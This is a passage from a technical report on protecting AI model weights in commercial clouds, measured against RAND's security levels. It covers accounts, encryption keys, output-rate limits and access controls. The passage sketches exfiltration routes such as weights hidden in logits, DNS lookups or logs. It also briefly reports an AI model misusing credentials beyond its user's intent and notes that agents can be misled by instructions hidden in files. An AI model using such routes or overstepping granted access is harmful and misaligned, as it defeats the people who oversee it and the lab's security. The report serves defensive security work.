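| Separate accounts in one organization | A boundary around each environment, and policies that bind account administrators | Grants, network rules and logs to maintain in every account | 15 | 26% |
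| Separate organization for weights | Protection from administrators of the company's main cloud | A second root, login system, pipeline and set of security tools | 6 | 11% |

The inputs are invented, and real attacks are not independent, since one good phishing campaign may catch several people. But the calculation shows how much the diagram can understate the risk. Counting only the five storage administrators gives 10 percent, when the risk in this example is 26 percent.

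Moving from one account to several takes little work compared with what it adds. Providers generally don't charge for an account itself, so most of what the move requires is engineers' time. Several accounts create more settings to get wrong, but in a single shared account, experiments, public services and weights all depend on one set of permissions. On AWS, a company with only one account also can't use service control policies to restrict it. Those policies require an organization, and the only account in an organization is its management account, which they don't bind.

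It is harder to argue that every lab should have a separate organization. It protects against the main organization's administrators only if the lab also separates the logins and the pipeline. If both organizations share a login system, that system's administrators can still reach the weights. Training and inference also need the weights. If they stay in the main organization, the lab must exempt them from its ban on outside access, and an intruder on an inference server can use that exemption. If they move to the new organization, they bring more people and software with them, which weakens the isolation. A separate organization makes most sense for a lab that worries about its own administrators and has enough staff to run two organizations well. The example lab has four people in security, so it would probably do better to secure the organization it has.

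### The ceiling for account isolation

Separate accounts can meet RAND's SL2 requirements for weight storage, access and logging. The lab must still encrypt the files and meet the staffing, testing and office measures, but nothing on the SL2 list requires stronger separation than an ordinary cloud organization can provide. The attackers SL2 addresses, opportunists with a few weeks and $10,000, are likely to try leaked keys, stolen passwords and badly configured storage. Keeping the weights in a separate account limits what each of these can open, as long as the settings are correct.

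At SL3, separate accounts are necessary, or nearly so, for a lab that keeps its weights in a commercial cloud. None of the SL3 storage measures mentions them, and a lab with its own building could do without them. But in a cloud, the rule that staff can't simply make another copy of the weights has to apply to administrators too, and in a single shared account administrators could remove that rule.

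Separate accounts are not sufficient at SL3, because any of the 15 people in the example could be the attacker, and the account boundary does little against someone with authority to change it. The boundary also does not restrict an inference server with permission to read the full weights. The lab cannot count the boundary and the organization policies as the two independent security layers that SL3 requires, since both rely on the provider's permission system and the same administrators can undo both.

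## What separate keys contribute, and up to which level

The example lab keeps its master keys in a separate account, so a thief who gets past the storage account's permissions still has to get past the key's permissions. How much protection this adds depends on who controls the key and whether a single failure can bypass both sets of permissions.

### One file and two keys

In *envelope encryption*, a data key encrypts the file and a master key encrypts the data key. When the lab uploads its 1 TB weight file, AWS's storage service requests a data key from the key management service, which generates one, encrypts a copy under the lab's master key, and returns both the unencrypted key and the encrypted copy. According to AWS, the storage service then encrypts the weights with the unencrypted key, removes that key from memory as soon as it can, and stores the encrypted copy with the file. Changing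 the master key therefore means re-encrypting only the 32-byte data key instead of the 1 TB file.

AWS keeps the master key inside HSMs throughout. Reading the file reverses these steps, so an inference server needs permission both to read the file and to decrypt with the master key.

AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* explains that the storage service returns either readable data or an error, never the encrypted file. The encryption therefore protects mainly against someone who obtains the provider's disks. For an intruder using the lab's own cloud logins, access to the master key is just one more permission to obtain.

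On Google Cloud and Azure, a reader usually doesn't need separate permission to use the key. Their storage services use the customer's master key under their own identity, so anyone with permission to read the file gets readable weights. A lab on either cloud can restore the second check by encrypting the weights before uploading them. Each server then downloads encrypted data and has to request the key separately.

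### Mistakes that a separate key catches

If a storage administrator accidentally opens the weight store to the public, but the weights are encrypted under the lab's own master key, outsiders get errors because they have no permission to decrypt. An AWS customer who wanted to publish files asked about this on AWS's help forum, in *How to make S3 bucket with CMK public?*, and was told that public files can't use a customer's own key and need the storage service's default encryption instead. AWS has applied that default to every new upload since January 2023, so if a store with default settings is exposed, anyone can read its files even though they are encrypted.

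The key can also make up for subtler errors. AWS's walkthrough includes a sample policy meant to let an administrator manage a store without reading its contents. The rule against reading lists the store but not the files inside it, so it doesn't block reading them. The administrator still can't open the files, because the key's policy doesn't include that role. Conversely, if a key administrator lets the whole company use the master key, the storage account still won't serve the weights.

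A separate key does nothing against a stolen role that can both read the stored weights and decrypt them, and the inference server's role must be able to do both. The training role only has to add weights, and AWS suggests giving such roles permission to encrypt but not to decrypt. But AWS accepts at most 5 GB in a single upload, so a 1 TB file has to be uploaded in parts, which requires permission to decrypt. Only the storage permissions then stop the training role from reading the finished model. The lab can fix this by giving each model its own master key.

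Files can also be encrypted with the wrong key. If a training job refers to the master key by its alias instead of its full identifier, AWS looks up the alias in the training account. The new checkpoint may then be encrypted with a key that the training account's administrators control. The storage account can reject uploads encrypted with any key but the right one, but this rule doesn't affect files already stored there, so the lab also has to search for old files encrypted with the wrong key.

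### Five ways to hold the master key

The table lists the lab's options on AWS, from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | Who can decrypt the weights | Who can revoke the key | How fast new reads stop | Cost in availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's default key | Anyone with permission to read the file | Only the provider | The lab can only withdraw storage permissions | None |
| Lab's own key, in the storage account | Roles with both permissions, and anyone the account's administrators add | The same administrators | Usually seconds, sometimes minutes | A mistaken change to the key stops every new read |
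| Lab's own key, in a separate account with its own administrators | Roles with both permissions; storage administrators can't add others alone | Administrators of the keys account | Usually seconds, sometimes minutes | As above, and a second team has to be on call |
| Single-tenant HSM | The same roles | Administrators of the keys account, or of the HSM | About as fast | The lab has to keep the HSMs running and backed up |
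| External key store | The same roles, if the lab's outside system also agrees | The lab, even if it has lost control of its cloud organization | Almost at once, except where a service briefly reuses a data key | An outage outside the cloud stops new reads; a lost key destroys the weights |

Only AWS can change who may use the default key, see a record of its use or delete it. AWS also offers a key that it manages in the customer's account, and the customer can log that key's use. The example lab couldn't use this second key for its weights because files encrypted with it can't be shared with other accounts, and the lab's inference servers are in a different account from its weight store.

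If the lab keeps its own encryption key in the same account as the weights, an administrator who could expose the weights could usually gain access to the key as well. According to AWS, nobody, not even the account's root user, may use the key without explicit permission. But the account's administrators can usually change the key's policy to grant that permission, or take on a role that can.

Moving the key to a separate account removes that power, because nobody can change a key's policy from another account (AWS, *Change a key policy*). The key's policy should name the inference server's role rather than the whole inference account. Otherwise, that account's administrators decide which of their roles may use the key.

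The earlier estimate that 15 people could open the lab's weights counted only storage permissions. With the key in a separate account, the five storage administrators can no longer open the weights with their own access, but the ten people who run the root, the deployment pipeline and the login system can still get into both accounts. Suppose three people administer the keys, and attackers again have a 2 percent chance of capturing each login in a year. The chance that they capture the login of at least one of the ten, or of both a storage administrator and a key administrator, is about 19 percent, compared with 26 percent before. If the lab also keeps the pipeline out of the keys account, the chance falls to about 14 percent, nearly all of it from people who can still get into both accounts.

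A single-tenant HSM changes which hardware holds the master key. On AWS, the key management service still checks permissions and passes requests on to the lab's HSMs, so the same roles can use the key as before. A thief with the inference server's role could therefore still use it.

According to AWS's *External key stores*, a lab using an external key store runs a key system and a proxy outside AWS. The proxy is a program that receives AWS's requests, and it can apply its own rules and keep its own log. AWS encrypts each data key with its own key and sends the result to the lab's system, which encrypts it again, so neither side can decrypt it alone. But once both sides have decrypted the data key, AWS's storage service receives it in readable form, as with an ordinary master key.

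AWS advises most customers against this option, because the extra work and the risk to availability and performance outweigh the "perceived security benefits". The performance argument is weaker for model weights, which consist of a few large files. AWS recommends a round trip of at most 35 milliseconds to the outside system. At that latency, if the lab splits its weights into 200 files that each need one key request, a new server spends seven seconds on keys even if it makes the requests one after another. Outages are a bigger worry, because if the outside system fails while demand is rising, the lab can't start new servers, although those already running carry on.

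### Revocation and running machines

If the lab finds an intruder and disables the master key, the change usually takes effect on AWS within a few seconds but can take several minutes, according to AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*. On Google Cloud, a disabled key typically works for up to another minute, and in exceptional cases for several hours, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency*. Google Cloud recommends also removing the user's permission, which takes effect within seconds. These delays matter because a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy 1 TB in about 13 minutes.

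Machines that already have a data key are harder to cut off. When a machine on AWS attaches an encrypted disk, the hardware keeps the disk's data key while the disk is attached. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that disabling the master key has no immediate effect on such a disk, and a disk can stay attached for months. An intruder on a training machine could keep reading the checkpoints there until the lab shuts down the machine or detaches its disks.

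Rotation replaces the master key's contents on a schedule but doesn't revoke anything. AWS keeps every old version so that old files stay readable, and anyone with permission to use the key keeps that permission. AWS writes that rotation brings no additional security benefit.

One cost-saving feature weakens both revocation and logging. It lets the storage service reuse an intermediate key for a limited time, which reduces the number of requests to the key management service. This cuts the cost of those requests by up to 99 percent, but the key management service's log then identifies only the store, not the file. A lab with a few hundred large weight files saves little and can leave the feature off.

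### Weights in memory

An accelerator, the chip that runs the model, must compute on decrypted weights. If the lab runs 40 copies of a 1 TB model, accelerator memory holds 40 TB of readable weights, while storage holds one encrypted terabyte. An intruder who controls one of the servers running the model can copy the weights from memory without requesting the file or the key. No arrangement of keys alone can prevent this. Confidential computing addresses the problem, and its hardware can first produce signed proof that it is running the expected code, as Anthropic describes.

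### RAND's requirements for keys

The default key is enough for SL1, which requires only 128-bit encryption. At SL2, RAND asks for 256-bit encryption, keys in a key management system, and authentication before anyone can use a decryption key. It wants this to give "cryptographic protection beyond just programmatic access control". A lab with its own master key can reasonably say that it meets this measure, because RAND names a Google key system as an example, even though a cloud key management service itself uses a programmatic check to decide whether to release a data key. It is harder to say that the default key meets the measure, because using it requires only permission to read the file.

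In 2024 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which recommends encrypting weights and keeping the keys in an HSM. AWS's ordinary key management service does this. At SL3, RAND also calls for devices that hold keys not to be used for less secure purposes or shared with other organizations. AWS's standard HSMs serve many customers, so they don't meet this measure as written. A single-tenant HSM does, and so does an external key store on hardware the lab reserves for that purpose.

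These options meet the SL3 measure only for the master key, because the data keys still pass through storage servers shared with other customers. A lab that interprets the measure strictly would encrypt the weights on its own dedicated machines and protect the data keys directly with its own HSM. This helps mainly against an attacker who has broken into the provider's shared machines, which probably few OC3 attackers could do.

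None of the five arrangements meets the SL4 requirement, because in all of them the data key exists outside a trusted execution environment (the hardware-isolated area used in confidential computing). RAND requires the environment to generate the key itself and never release it. Only audited, signed code may use the key, and that code may output only the model's responses. Releasing the key only after attestation, a check of signed proof of what code the environment is running, would achieve part of the same goal but wouldn't match RAND's wording.

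At SL5, RAND rules out any way of recovering a lost key, because a thief could use the recovery procedure by posing as a locked-out employee. Ordinary cloud keys don't meet this measure because the provider takes responsibility for preserving them, and on AWS an administrator has at least seven days to cancel a key's deletion. An external key with no backup does meet it. If the lab loses that key, it loses the weights. It also loses them if AWS's half of the pair is deleted, even if the lab still has its own half. A lab could therefore meet this SL5 measure while remaining far from SL5 overall, and would risk losing an expensive model to do so.

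### Whether accounts and keys count as two layers

RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The security team must believe that each layer would hold even if all the others had failed completely. Reviewers test each layer separately, and if one fails, they count the whole system as failed.

AWS calls a key's policy an independent access control. In its walkthrough, a server reads a file, a key administrator removes the server's role from the key's policy, and the server's next request fails although its storage permissions haven't changed. This separation also holds up in the example lab. Even if every storage administrator worked for the attacker, they could open the weight store but couldn't use the key, while corrupt key administrators would have no file to decrypt. Accounts and keys therefore look like two layers, as long as the two groups have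 separate logins.

The same permission system and root administrators control access to the key and to the stored weights. This is an argument against counting the two access checks as separate controls, and it already ruled out counting account boundaries and organization policies separately. An attacker could pass both checks by exploiting a flaw in the permission system or by using a stolen provider signing key to create a false identity. The attacker would then get readable weights, because the storage service decrypts them for anyone who passes the checks.

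Adding more checks does little to reduce the risk that the permission system they share will fail. Suppose each check has a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, and the permission system has a 1 percent chance of failing and defeating every check. If the failures are otherwise independent, the chance that two checks both fail is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05², or about 1.25 percent, compared with 0.25 percent without the shared system. With four or eight checks on the same system, the chance that all of them fail is still about 1 percent. The percentages are invented, but they show why a lab can't reach RAND's four or eight layers by adding more accounts and keys on one cloud.

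RAND's definition supports the stricter count. It judges each layer on the assumption that everything else has failed, including the permission system, and RAND calls for layers because of zero-days. Separate accounts and keys give the lab two defenses against configuration mistakes and against a single corrupt administrator, but they don't provide the two independent layers that SL3 requires.

An external key store can provide the missing independence, but only if its proxy checks something that AWS doesn't supply, such as the lab's own schedule of server starts. The proxy can restrict which roles may decrypt, but it relies on AWS to identify the role, so someone who has deceived AWS's permission system would appear to the proxy as a trusted role. If the proxy also checks the schedule, it can refuse a request that arrives when no server is due to start, whatever identity AWS reports.

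With such a check, storage permissions and keys can plausibly count as two layers for the stored file. Neither stops an intruder on a running inference server, because the server has already read and decrypted the weights. To stop an OC3 attacker there, the lab has to limit what the server can do with the weights after loading them.

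## Limiting who can reach the weights and how much data can leave

Separate accounts and keys don't stop an attacker who takes over an inference server, which has to hold readable weights, or bribes a researcher who runs experiments on them. To reduce this risk, RAND's SL3 list includes capping the number of people with each kind of access, making that access temporary and requiring a second person to approve sensitive changes. It also requires authorized users to work through a permitted interface instead of reading the weights directly. "Permitted interface" is RAND's term for a reviewed way of working with the weights that makes them hard to copy.

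### Ceilings on people

RAND sets a separate limit for each kind of access. The percentages in the table, which are not RAND's, again assume an independent 2 percent chance per person per year. Here that chance covers an attacker recruiting a login's owner as well as stealing the login.

| Kind of access | RAND's ceiling at SL3 | Chance that attackers gain at least one person | Chance that they gain at least two |
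|---|---|---|---|
| Making full copies of the weights | 20 people | 33% | 6% |
| Direct access on an isolated network | 50 people | 64% | 26% |
| Running any code behind an output-rate limit | 100 people | 87% | 60% |

If 100 people have access, attackers will probably control at least one of them within a year, so the output-rate limit has to work even against an insider. That limit doesn't restrict people who have permission to copy the weights, which is presumably why RAND gives that permission to the fewest people.

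Some experts wanted access cut to the low tens of people, and RAND's ceilings meet that demand only for copying the weights. For other work, RAND argues that restrictive interfaces greatly ease the trade-off between security and productivity. The table gives some support to both sides. Cutting access from 100 people to 20 helps a good deal but still leaves attackers a one-in-three chance of compromising at least one of them. Requiring two of the 20 to act together lowers the chance to 6 percent, if the second person really checks what the first is doing.

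In the example lab, ten people run the root, the deployment pipeline and the login system, well under the ceiling of 20. But the lab still fails the measure, because each of them can copy the weights alone and RAND requires several people to approve every copy. To fix this, the lab has to remove their standing administrator rights and make every permission change through code that two people approve.

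### Access that expires

At SL3, nobody may have persistent access, so people renew their permissions periodically. They view sensitive code in a browser instead of keeping a copy on a laptop. Security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect, and RAND concedes that this review may cause significant delay.

Cloud providers supply most of the tools needed to limit who can reach the weights. Azure's Privileged Identity Management and Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager let an engineer use a role for a fixed time after a colleague approves the request. On AWS, the lab can build the same thing from a small approval program and ordinary roles, whose credentials last one hour by default and 12 hours at most. Withdrawing the engineer's permission does not cancel credentials that AWS has already issued, so in an emergency the lab also has to add a rule that rejects older sessions.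 Because the approval program can give anyone access to the weights, it needs as much protection as the deployment pipeline.

Expiry limits how long a stolen login works but not how much data the thief can take in that time. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy the lab's 1 TB of weights four times in an hour. To keep an hour's theft below 1 percent of the weights, the lab would have to limit the connection to about 22 megabits per second.

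A second approver also protects less when the attacker works fast. Someone who controls several employees' devices could propose a malicious change at midnight and approve it a minute later. RAND addresses this at SL4 by making changes to the weight interface's code wait at least 24 hours, so that others can see them and object.

### Three permitted interfaces

RAND suggests three kinds of interface and leaves the security team free to reject any of them or add others.

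**Reviewed functions.** The security team certifies a small set of functions as hard to abuse. For ordinary use of the model, the function accepts only text and returns either tokens (the word pieces the model writes) or logits (the scores it gives each possible next token). For fine-tuning, trusted researchers get two functions, neither of which returns weights. The first takes input vectors (the numerical form of the text), runs the model forward and returns the results of its final layer. The second takes gradients for that layer (numbers showing how to adjust it) and returns the gradients for the inputs.

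The review has to be strict because a function can leak the weights without containing any code that copies them. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the weight at a given position, which a thief can call repeatedly to read every weight. Another example is a function that runs the model with any loss function the user supplies and returns the result. A loss function is a formula that scores the model's output, and an engineer can write one whose value reveals the weights.

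Returning logits also lets much more data out through this interface. If the model chooses among 100,000 tokens and each score takes two bytes, every token comes with 200 KB of scores, in which malicious code on the server could hide weights. At 100 tokens a second, 250 GB would leave in about three and a half hours. The lab can avoid most of this extra output by returning only the top few scores.

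In the example lab, these functions run on servers in the inference account. A private endpoint, a network connection that leads to only one service, lets the research account call the functions without reaching the servers. Nobody logs in to the servers. The lab also has to withhold permission for tools such as AWS's Session Manager and Azure's Run Command, which let an administrator run commands on a machine through the control plane even when the network blocks logins.

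Researchers can upload any code and data to a server that holds the weights, but the server can send data back only at a low rate. RAND's example is 400 KB an hour, with a total of less than 1 percent of the weights per year.

The lab can build this on a private network with no route to the internet. One storage location accepts uploads, and everything that leaves has to pass through an egress proxy, a server that counts each person's outgoing bytes and stops at the quota. Cloud networks let a customer choose where traffic may go, but generally not how many kilobytes may go there in an hour, so the lab has to write that part itself. It also has to close the routes around the proxy:

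- A program can print weights into its log, which the lab then helpfully sends to the logging account.
- It can hide data in the website names it looks up. AWS's name service answers such lookups by default, even from a network with no internet route.
- An administrator can copy the server's disk through the control plane, and that copy never passes through the proxy.

Researchers also can't work interactively. A remote desktop streaming at 5 megabits per second would use up the 400 KB hourly limit in less than a second, so they have to submit jobs and wait for small result files instead.

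In **an isolated room**, engineers may run anything and produce unlimited output on a computer or network with no outside connections, as long as nobody can carry a storage device in or out. This relies on people being unable to take much away in their heads or on paper. RAND considers it promising for the most flexible work, but it costs more and is hard to scale, and hidden digital devices may become harder to detect.

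A cloud account cannot provide this room. Even if a private cloud network has no internet route, engineers connect to it from elsewhere, and an administrator can change its connections through the control plane in seconds. A lab that works entirely in ordinary cloud accounts therefore has to rely on reviewed functions and output-rate limits.

### Research tools that expose the weights

RAND notes that many existing workflows fit none of the three interfaces because they give the user full access to the weights. It mentions popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behavior, but names no products. In PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, a single call returns every weight in a loaded model, so anyone who can run that call can copy the weights. That includes a researcher with a notebook that loads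 a checkpoint, an engineer who attaches a debugger to a training job, and anyone with a command line on a machine that runs the model. Interpretability libraries usually expose the weights in the same way, because they load the whole model into the researcher's own program.

The lab can keep such tools if it moves the model to a server behind an output-rate limit and sends the researcher's code there. But interpretability researchers often study activations, the intermediate values that a model computes as it processes text. A model with 100 layers and 16,000 values per layer, at two bytes each, produces 3.2 MB of activations for a single token, which would take eight hours to export at 400 KB an hour. The researcher would have to analyze them on the server and export only a summary, such as a table of a thousand numbers. Much published interpretability work could probably be done this way,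 but someone would have to rewrite the tools first.

### What the output-rate limits allow

The next table applies RAND's example limits to the example lab, but the results are not RAND's. The last column uses a 250 GB copy because RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will take only four bits of each weight. Models stored that way still perform decently. Storing the lab's 500 billion parameters that way takes 250 GB instead of 1 TB.

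| RAND's example limit | Data per year | Share of 1 TB | Time to remove a 250 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400 KB an hour from one server | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 71 years |
| SL3: 1% of the weights per year in total | 10 GB | 1% | 25 years |
| SL3: 1 GB a month for one account | 12 GB | 1.2% | 21 years |
| SL3: 1 GB a month for each of 50 accounts | 600 GB | 60% | 5 months |
| SL4: 5% of the weights per year in total | 50 GB | 5% | 5 years |
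| SL5: 50 GB a month from the isolated network | 600 GB | 60% | 5 months |

RAND describes 400 KB an hour as "about 100 bits per second", but the rate is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, per second. RAND probably meant bytes. A lab that set its limit at 100 bits per second would allow only 45 KB an hour, about a ninth of what RAND seems to have intended.

The monthly quotas are a bigger problem. For a 1 TB model, one researcher who uses the full 1 GB every month exceeds the 1 percent cap in a year, and fifty researchers exceed it sixtyfold. Fifty such quotas would stay within the cap only if the model were at least about 60 TB. To keep fifty accounts within the cap, the example lab would have to limit each to about 17 MB a month.

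RAND argues that even several researchers using their full quotas would need so long that the theft becomes less feasible or less useful. This is convincing for one corrupt researcher, who would need 21 years. But an intruder who takes over the research server could send data out under all fifty accounts without recruiting any researchers. The theft would then take five months, about as long as RAND expects an OC3 group's operation to last. The proxy therefore has to limit the total data leaving the server as well as the amount each person can send.

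RAND also recommends a wide safety margin. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the model process each token, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory. For the lab, that means 100 GB at most, and 1 percent of that is 1 GB a year for the entire research staff, or about 114 KB an hour. RAND accepts that output-rate limits may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

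Output-rate limits protect the weights only because the weights are large. An hourly allowance of 400 KB would still let a researcher send out about 65,000 words of notes on the lab's training methods, enough to fill a book. The limits therefore do little to prevent theft of the ideas that RAND's 2026 follow-up is meant to protect.

Experts disagree about whether such limits are worth having. For research at SL3, the arithmetic supports them, provided that the lab caps the total data that can leave and researchers can accept small result files. The critics have a much stronger case when the limit also covers the text the model sends to customers.

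### Serving customers at SL3 and SL4

At SL3 the output-rate limit applies only to researchers who run their own code. Customers' text leaves through a reviewed function, with no cap on the total. If the lab runs 40 copies of its model and each produces 2,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, about 10 TB of text leaves every year, ten times the size of the weights. Hiding a 250 GB copy in that traffic over a year would increase it by only 2.5 percent, and an alarm that measured volume alone would probably miss it.

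RAND's SL3 list therefore adds checks on the traffic itself. The lab watches for large amounts of output that no human could read, adds up each user's activity across many small sessions and looks for patterns across all users. It also limits how fast any one login can use the model. RAND estimates that at 100 tokens a second, a thief would likely need months to extract the weights. At four bytes per token, even the 250 GB copy would take one login about 20 years, but a thief with 100 logins could finish in ten weeks. The combined monitoring is meant to catch such an attack.

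At SL4, RAND extends the limit to every continuous connection out of the physically separate machine, room or data center that holds the weights, and wants hardware to enforce it. Its example limit of 5 percent a year would allow the lab 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 KB (400 tokens) a second. Four customers receiving 100 tokens a second each would use all of it.

The lab could spread its 40 copies over several protected setups, which RAND allows. But a single copy produces 2,000 tokens a second, so even in its own setup the cap would leave it idle four-fifths of the time. Compressing the text might raise the limit to a thousand tokens a second or more, which still isn't enough. If the lab instead raised the cap to fit all its traffic from one setup, data equal to 1,000 percent of the weights' size could leave each year, and the cap would no longer prevent theft. RAND says the right threshold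 needs more research. The example figure suits a model with a few internal users but rules out running a large public service from one protected setup.

The SL5 limit of 50 GB a month is twelve times the SL4 example, but it applies to a completely isolated network for training and research, where data is rarely taken out and several people must approve each removal. Each disc or other device may hold at most 1 percent of the weights, or 10 GB for this model. A thief would need to get 25 full discs past the reviewers, at no more than five a month. The SL5 limit is also a fixed number of gigabytes, so it becomes stricter as models grow. For a 10 TB model, it would allow 6 percent of the weights to leave per year instead of 60 percent.

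### What Anthropic has deployed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a level on the company's own scale of protections and is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic called the controls experimental and gave no rate. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not that low in May 2025. To set any limit, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and this improved its ability to detect attacks.

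The same document describes a two-party system for access to the weights. An employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's authorization at the time of the request, and access then expires automatically. This closely matches RAND's measures on persistent access and approval. But Anthropic excluded from its ASL-3 goals any insider who has access to systems that process weights or can request it temporarily, and RAND's SL3 is supposed to protect the weights from those insiders. The system should still make a stolen login much less useful, and a corrupt employee would have to deceive a colleague.

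In a shorter announcement, Anthropic named egress controls and defenses against more sophisticated insiders as areas for further work. By February 2026, it listed several controls that work like those in the example lab, though its goal still excluded sophisticated insiders. Privileged cloud logins must reauthenticate every hour, requests for sensitive resources fail if they come from outside approved networks, and cloud policies prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. Anthropic said the egress limits make stealing several terabytes slower and easier to detect, which is a more modest aim than preventing the theft. It again published no rate, so an outsider can't tell whether a thief would need hours or decades.

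Anthropic has also explored isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted they were feasible within one to two years, according to its *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets. By October, it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security practices, mostly to measure how much these practices reduced productivity. It had not put much work into the corresponding physical controls. It plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments in the near future.

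### Whether AI agents count toward the ceilings

RAND's ceilings limit the number of people with access, and they date from 2024, before AI agents routinely held powerful credentials. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude now routinely gets enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had used login credentials in ways its user did not intend, though very rarely. Some, but not all, of the company's autonomous coding agents ran in sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach.

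It makes sense to count agents along with the people who can read the weights, even though the inference server's role can also read all of them and isn't counted. Both are programs, but the server runs code that people reviewed in advance, while an agent decides what to run as it goes, which is also what makes a researcher's access risky. An attacker can't bribe an agent with money but can mislead it with instructions hidden in a file. Agents that run on the same model also share its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on all of them.

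Anthropic already treats its models as possible insider threats. It plans to analyze records of its AI development for worrying behavior by insiders, "both human and AI". Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists model weight security among the measures that block harmful actions when the company uses its own models.

Suppose 60 of the example lab's researchers each run five agents. If every agent has its own login and quota, 360 identities can run code on the weights, far above RAND's ceiling of 100. If the agents use the researchers' logins, the count stays at 60, but nobody can tell from the logs whether a person or an agent acted. The lab would do better to give each agent its own login but have it draw on its researcher's quota. The number of agents running then doesn't affect the total amount of data that can leave, and an agent needs to count as a person only if it has its own quota. This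 fits RAND's wording, which limits the number of "accounts or identities" that receive a quota. No agent needs permission to copy the full weights.

Agents can also make the second approver less careful. Anthropic found that users of its coding tool approved about 93 percent of the agent's permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the requests piled up. Most of those requests were probably harmless, and none involved access to weights, but a colleague who has to approve hundreds of agents' requests a day is likely to become less attentive too. Having another AI model approve the requests would save time, but if the same model writes and approves a change to the weight interface, a single trick may get past both steps. The lab therefore still needs the two people RAND requires.

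## Why a standard commercial region misses the written SL3 benchmark

The example lab could adopt every control described so far and still miss two SL3 measures, because both concern hardware and networks that the provider runs. The first requires a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, for which RAND accepts GovCloud but not standard AWS. The second prohibits machines that hold weights or encryption keys from being used for less secure work or shared with other organizations.

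Renting whole machines and moving to GovCloud are separate purchases. A lab that rents whole machines in a standard region, which is open to any customer, still uses the standard network, and a lab that moves to GovCloud may still share machines with other customers there.

### What the lab can rent

The options below are AWS's, since RAND uses AWS as its example. B200 and B300 are recent NVIDIA AI chips.

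| Option | What it changes | What the lab still shares with other customers | Who may use it | B200 or B300 chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-machine accelerator instance | Leaves no room for another customer on the machine | Network, storage service, control plane, provider staff, building | Any customer | Both |
| Dedicated Instance or Dedicated Host | AWS reserves the physical server for one account | The same, including network disks | Any customer | Neither on Dedicated Hosts |
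| Reserved cluster | Guarantees a group of nearby machines for a fixed time | The same | Any customer | Both |
| Government region | Separate sites, network and logins; only US citizens administer it | All of the above, but only with other customers of that region | US customers, including private companies | Both |
| Classified region | No connection to the internet | The same, with other classified users | US agencies and contractors with classified work | None announced |

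The first option costs the lab little, because its model needs a whole machine anyway. AWS's *Specifications for Amazon EC2 accelerated computing instances* lists B200 and B300 machines in only one size, with eight chips. A customer who rents one probably gets the entire server, but this is an inference from the table, so the lab should ask AWS to confirm it. AWS also offers the older H100 in a single-chip size, so a lab that uses H100s has to choose the eight-chip size.

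A machine with eight B200 chips has 1,432 GiB of GPU memory. The lab's 1 TB of weights takes up about 931 GiB, which leaves about 500 GiB for the text the model is processing. The lab's 40 copies therefore need 40 machines. Each machine also has up to 30 TB of local drives, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances*, so the lab doesn't have to put decrypted weights on a network disk.

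That helps because network disks are on shared hardware even when the machine using them is not. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances* lists this as a limit of its dedicated option, which otherwise reserves a physical server for a single account. The server is closed even to other accounts that the same company pays for, which gives the lab's seven accounts another use. A Dedicated Instance in the inference account never shares a server with an experiment in the research account, so it also satisfies RAND's ban on sharing with the lab's own less secure work. However, a Dedicated Instance may share its server with non-dedicated machines from the same account, so the lab should make every machine in that account dedicated or keep other work out of it.

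A Dedicated Host lets the customer control which physical server each virtual machine runs on, but AWS says it is no more secure than a Dedicated Instance. AWS doesn't offer Dedicated Hosts for its B200, B300, H100 or H200 machines. It does offer them for a machine with eight RTX PRO chips and 768 GiB of accelerator memory, which could run the lab's model only if the lab stored each weight in eight bits instead of 16. Dedicated Hosts are also a poor choice for large training jobs because, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts*, they can't join placement groups, which put machines close together so that they can exchange data quickly.

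Dedicated hardware is more useful for the lab's small servers. The egress proxy, the deployment pipeline and the program that approves access to the weights might each need only a fraction of a physical machine, so by default they could share one with other cloud customers. Some of them hold credentials that give access to the weights.

Reserving a cluster guarantees capacity but adds no isolation of its own. AWS (2026) announced in June that GovCloud customers can reserve between one and 64 accelerator machines for up to six months. These machines belong to clusters that AWS says can reach tens of thousands of chips, and other customers presumably use the rest. A full reservation would fit the lab's 40 copies and leave 24 machines for research. It provides 512 chips for half a year, or 256 chip-years. RAND cites an estimate of thousands of chip-years for training GPT-4, though on slower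 chips, so the largest training runs would need another arrangement.

### Moving to a government region

A lack of suitable chips is now a much weaker reason for a lab to reject GovCloud than it might have been a few years ago. AWS (2026) added B200 machines to GovCloud's western region in May, and by August the eastern region had B300 machines, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the Asia Pacific (Seoul)* (2026).

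AWS physically isolates GovCloud from its other regions and runs it on a separate network. Only US citizens may administer it. GovCloud has its own logins, which don't work elsewhere, and it doesn't accept logins from standard regions. When a customer signs up, AWS checks that it is a US entity and that a US person will manage its credentials. Customers don't have to be government bodies or do government work. An American AI company can therefore use GovCloud, but a British one would need a US entity.

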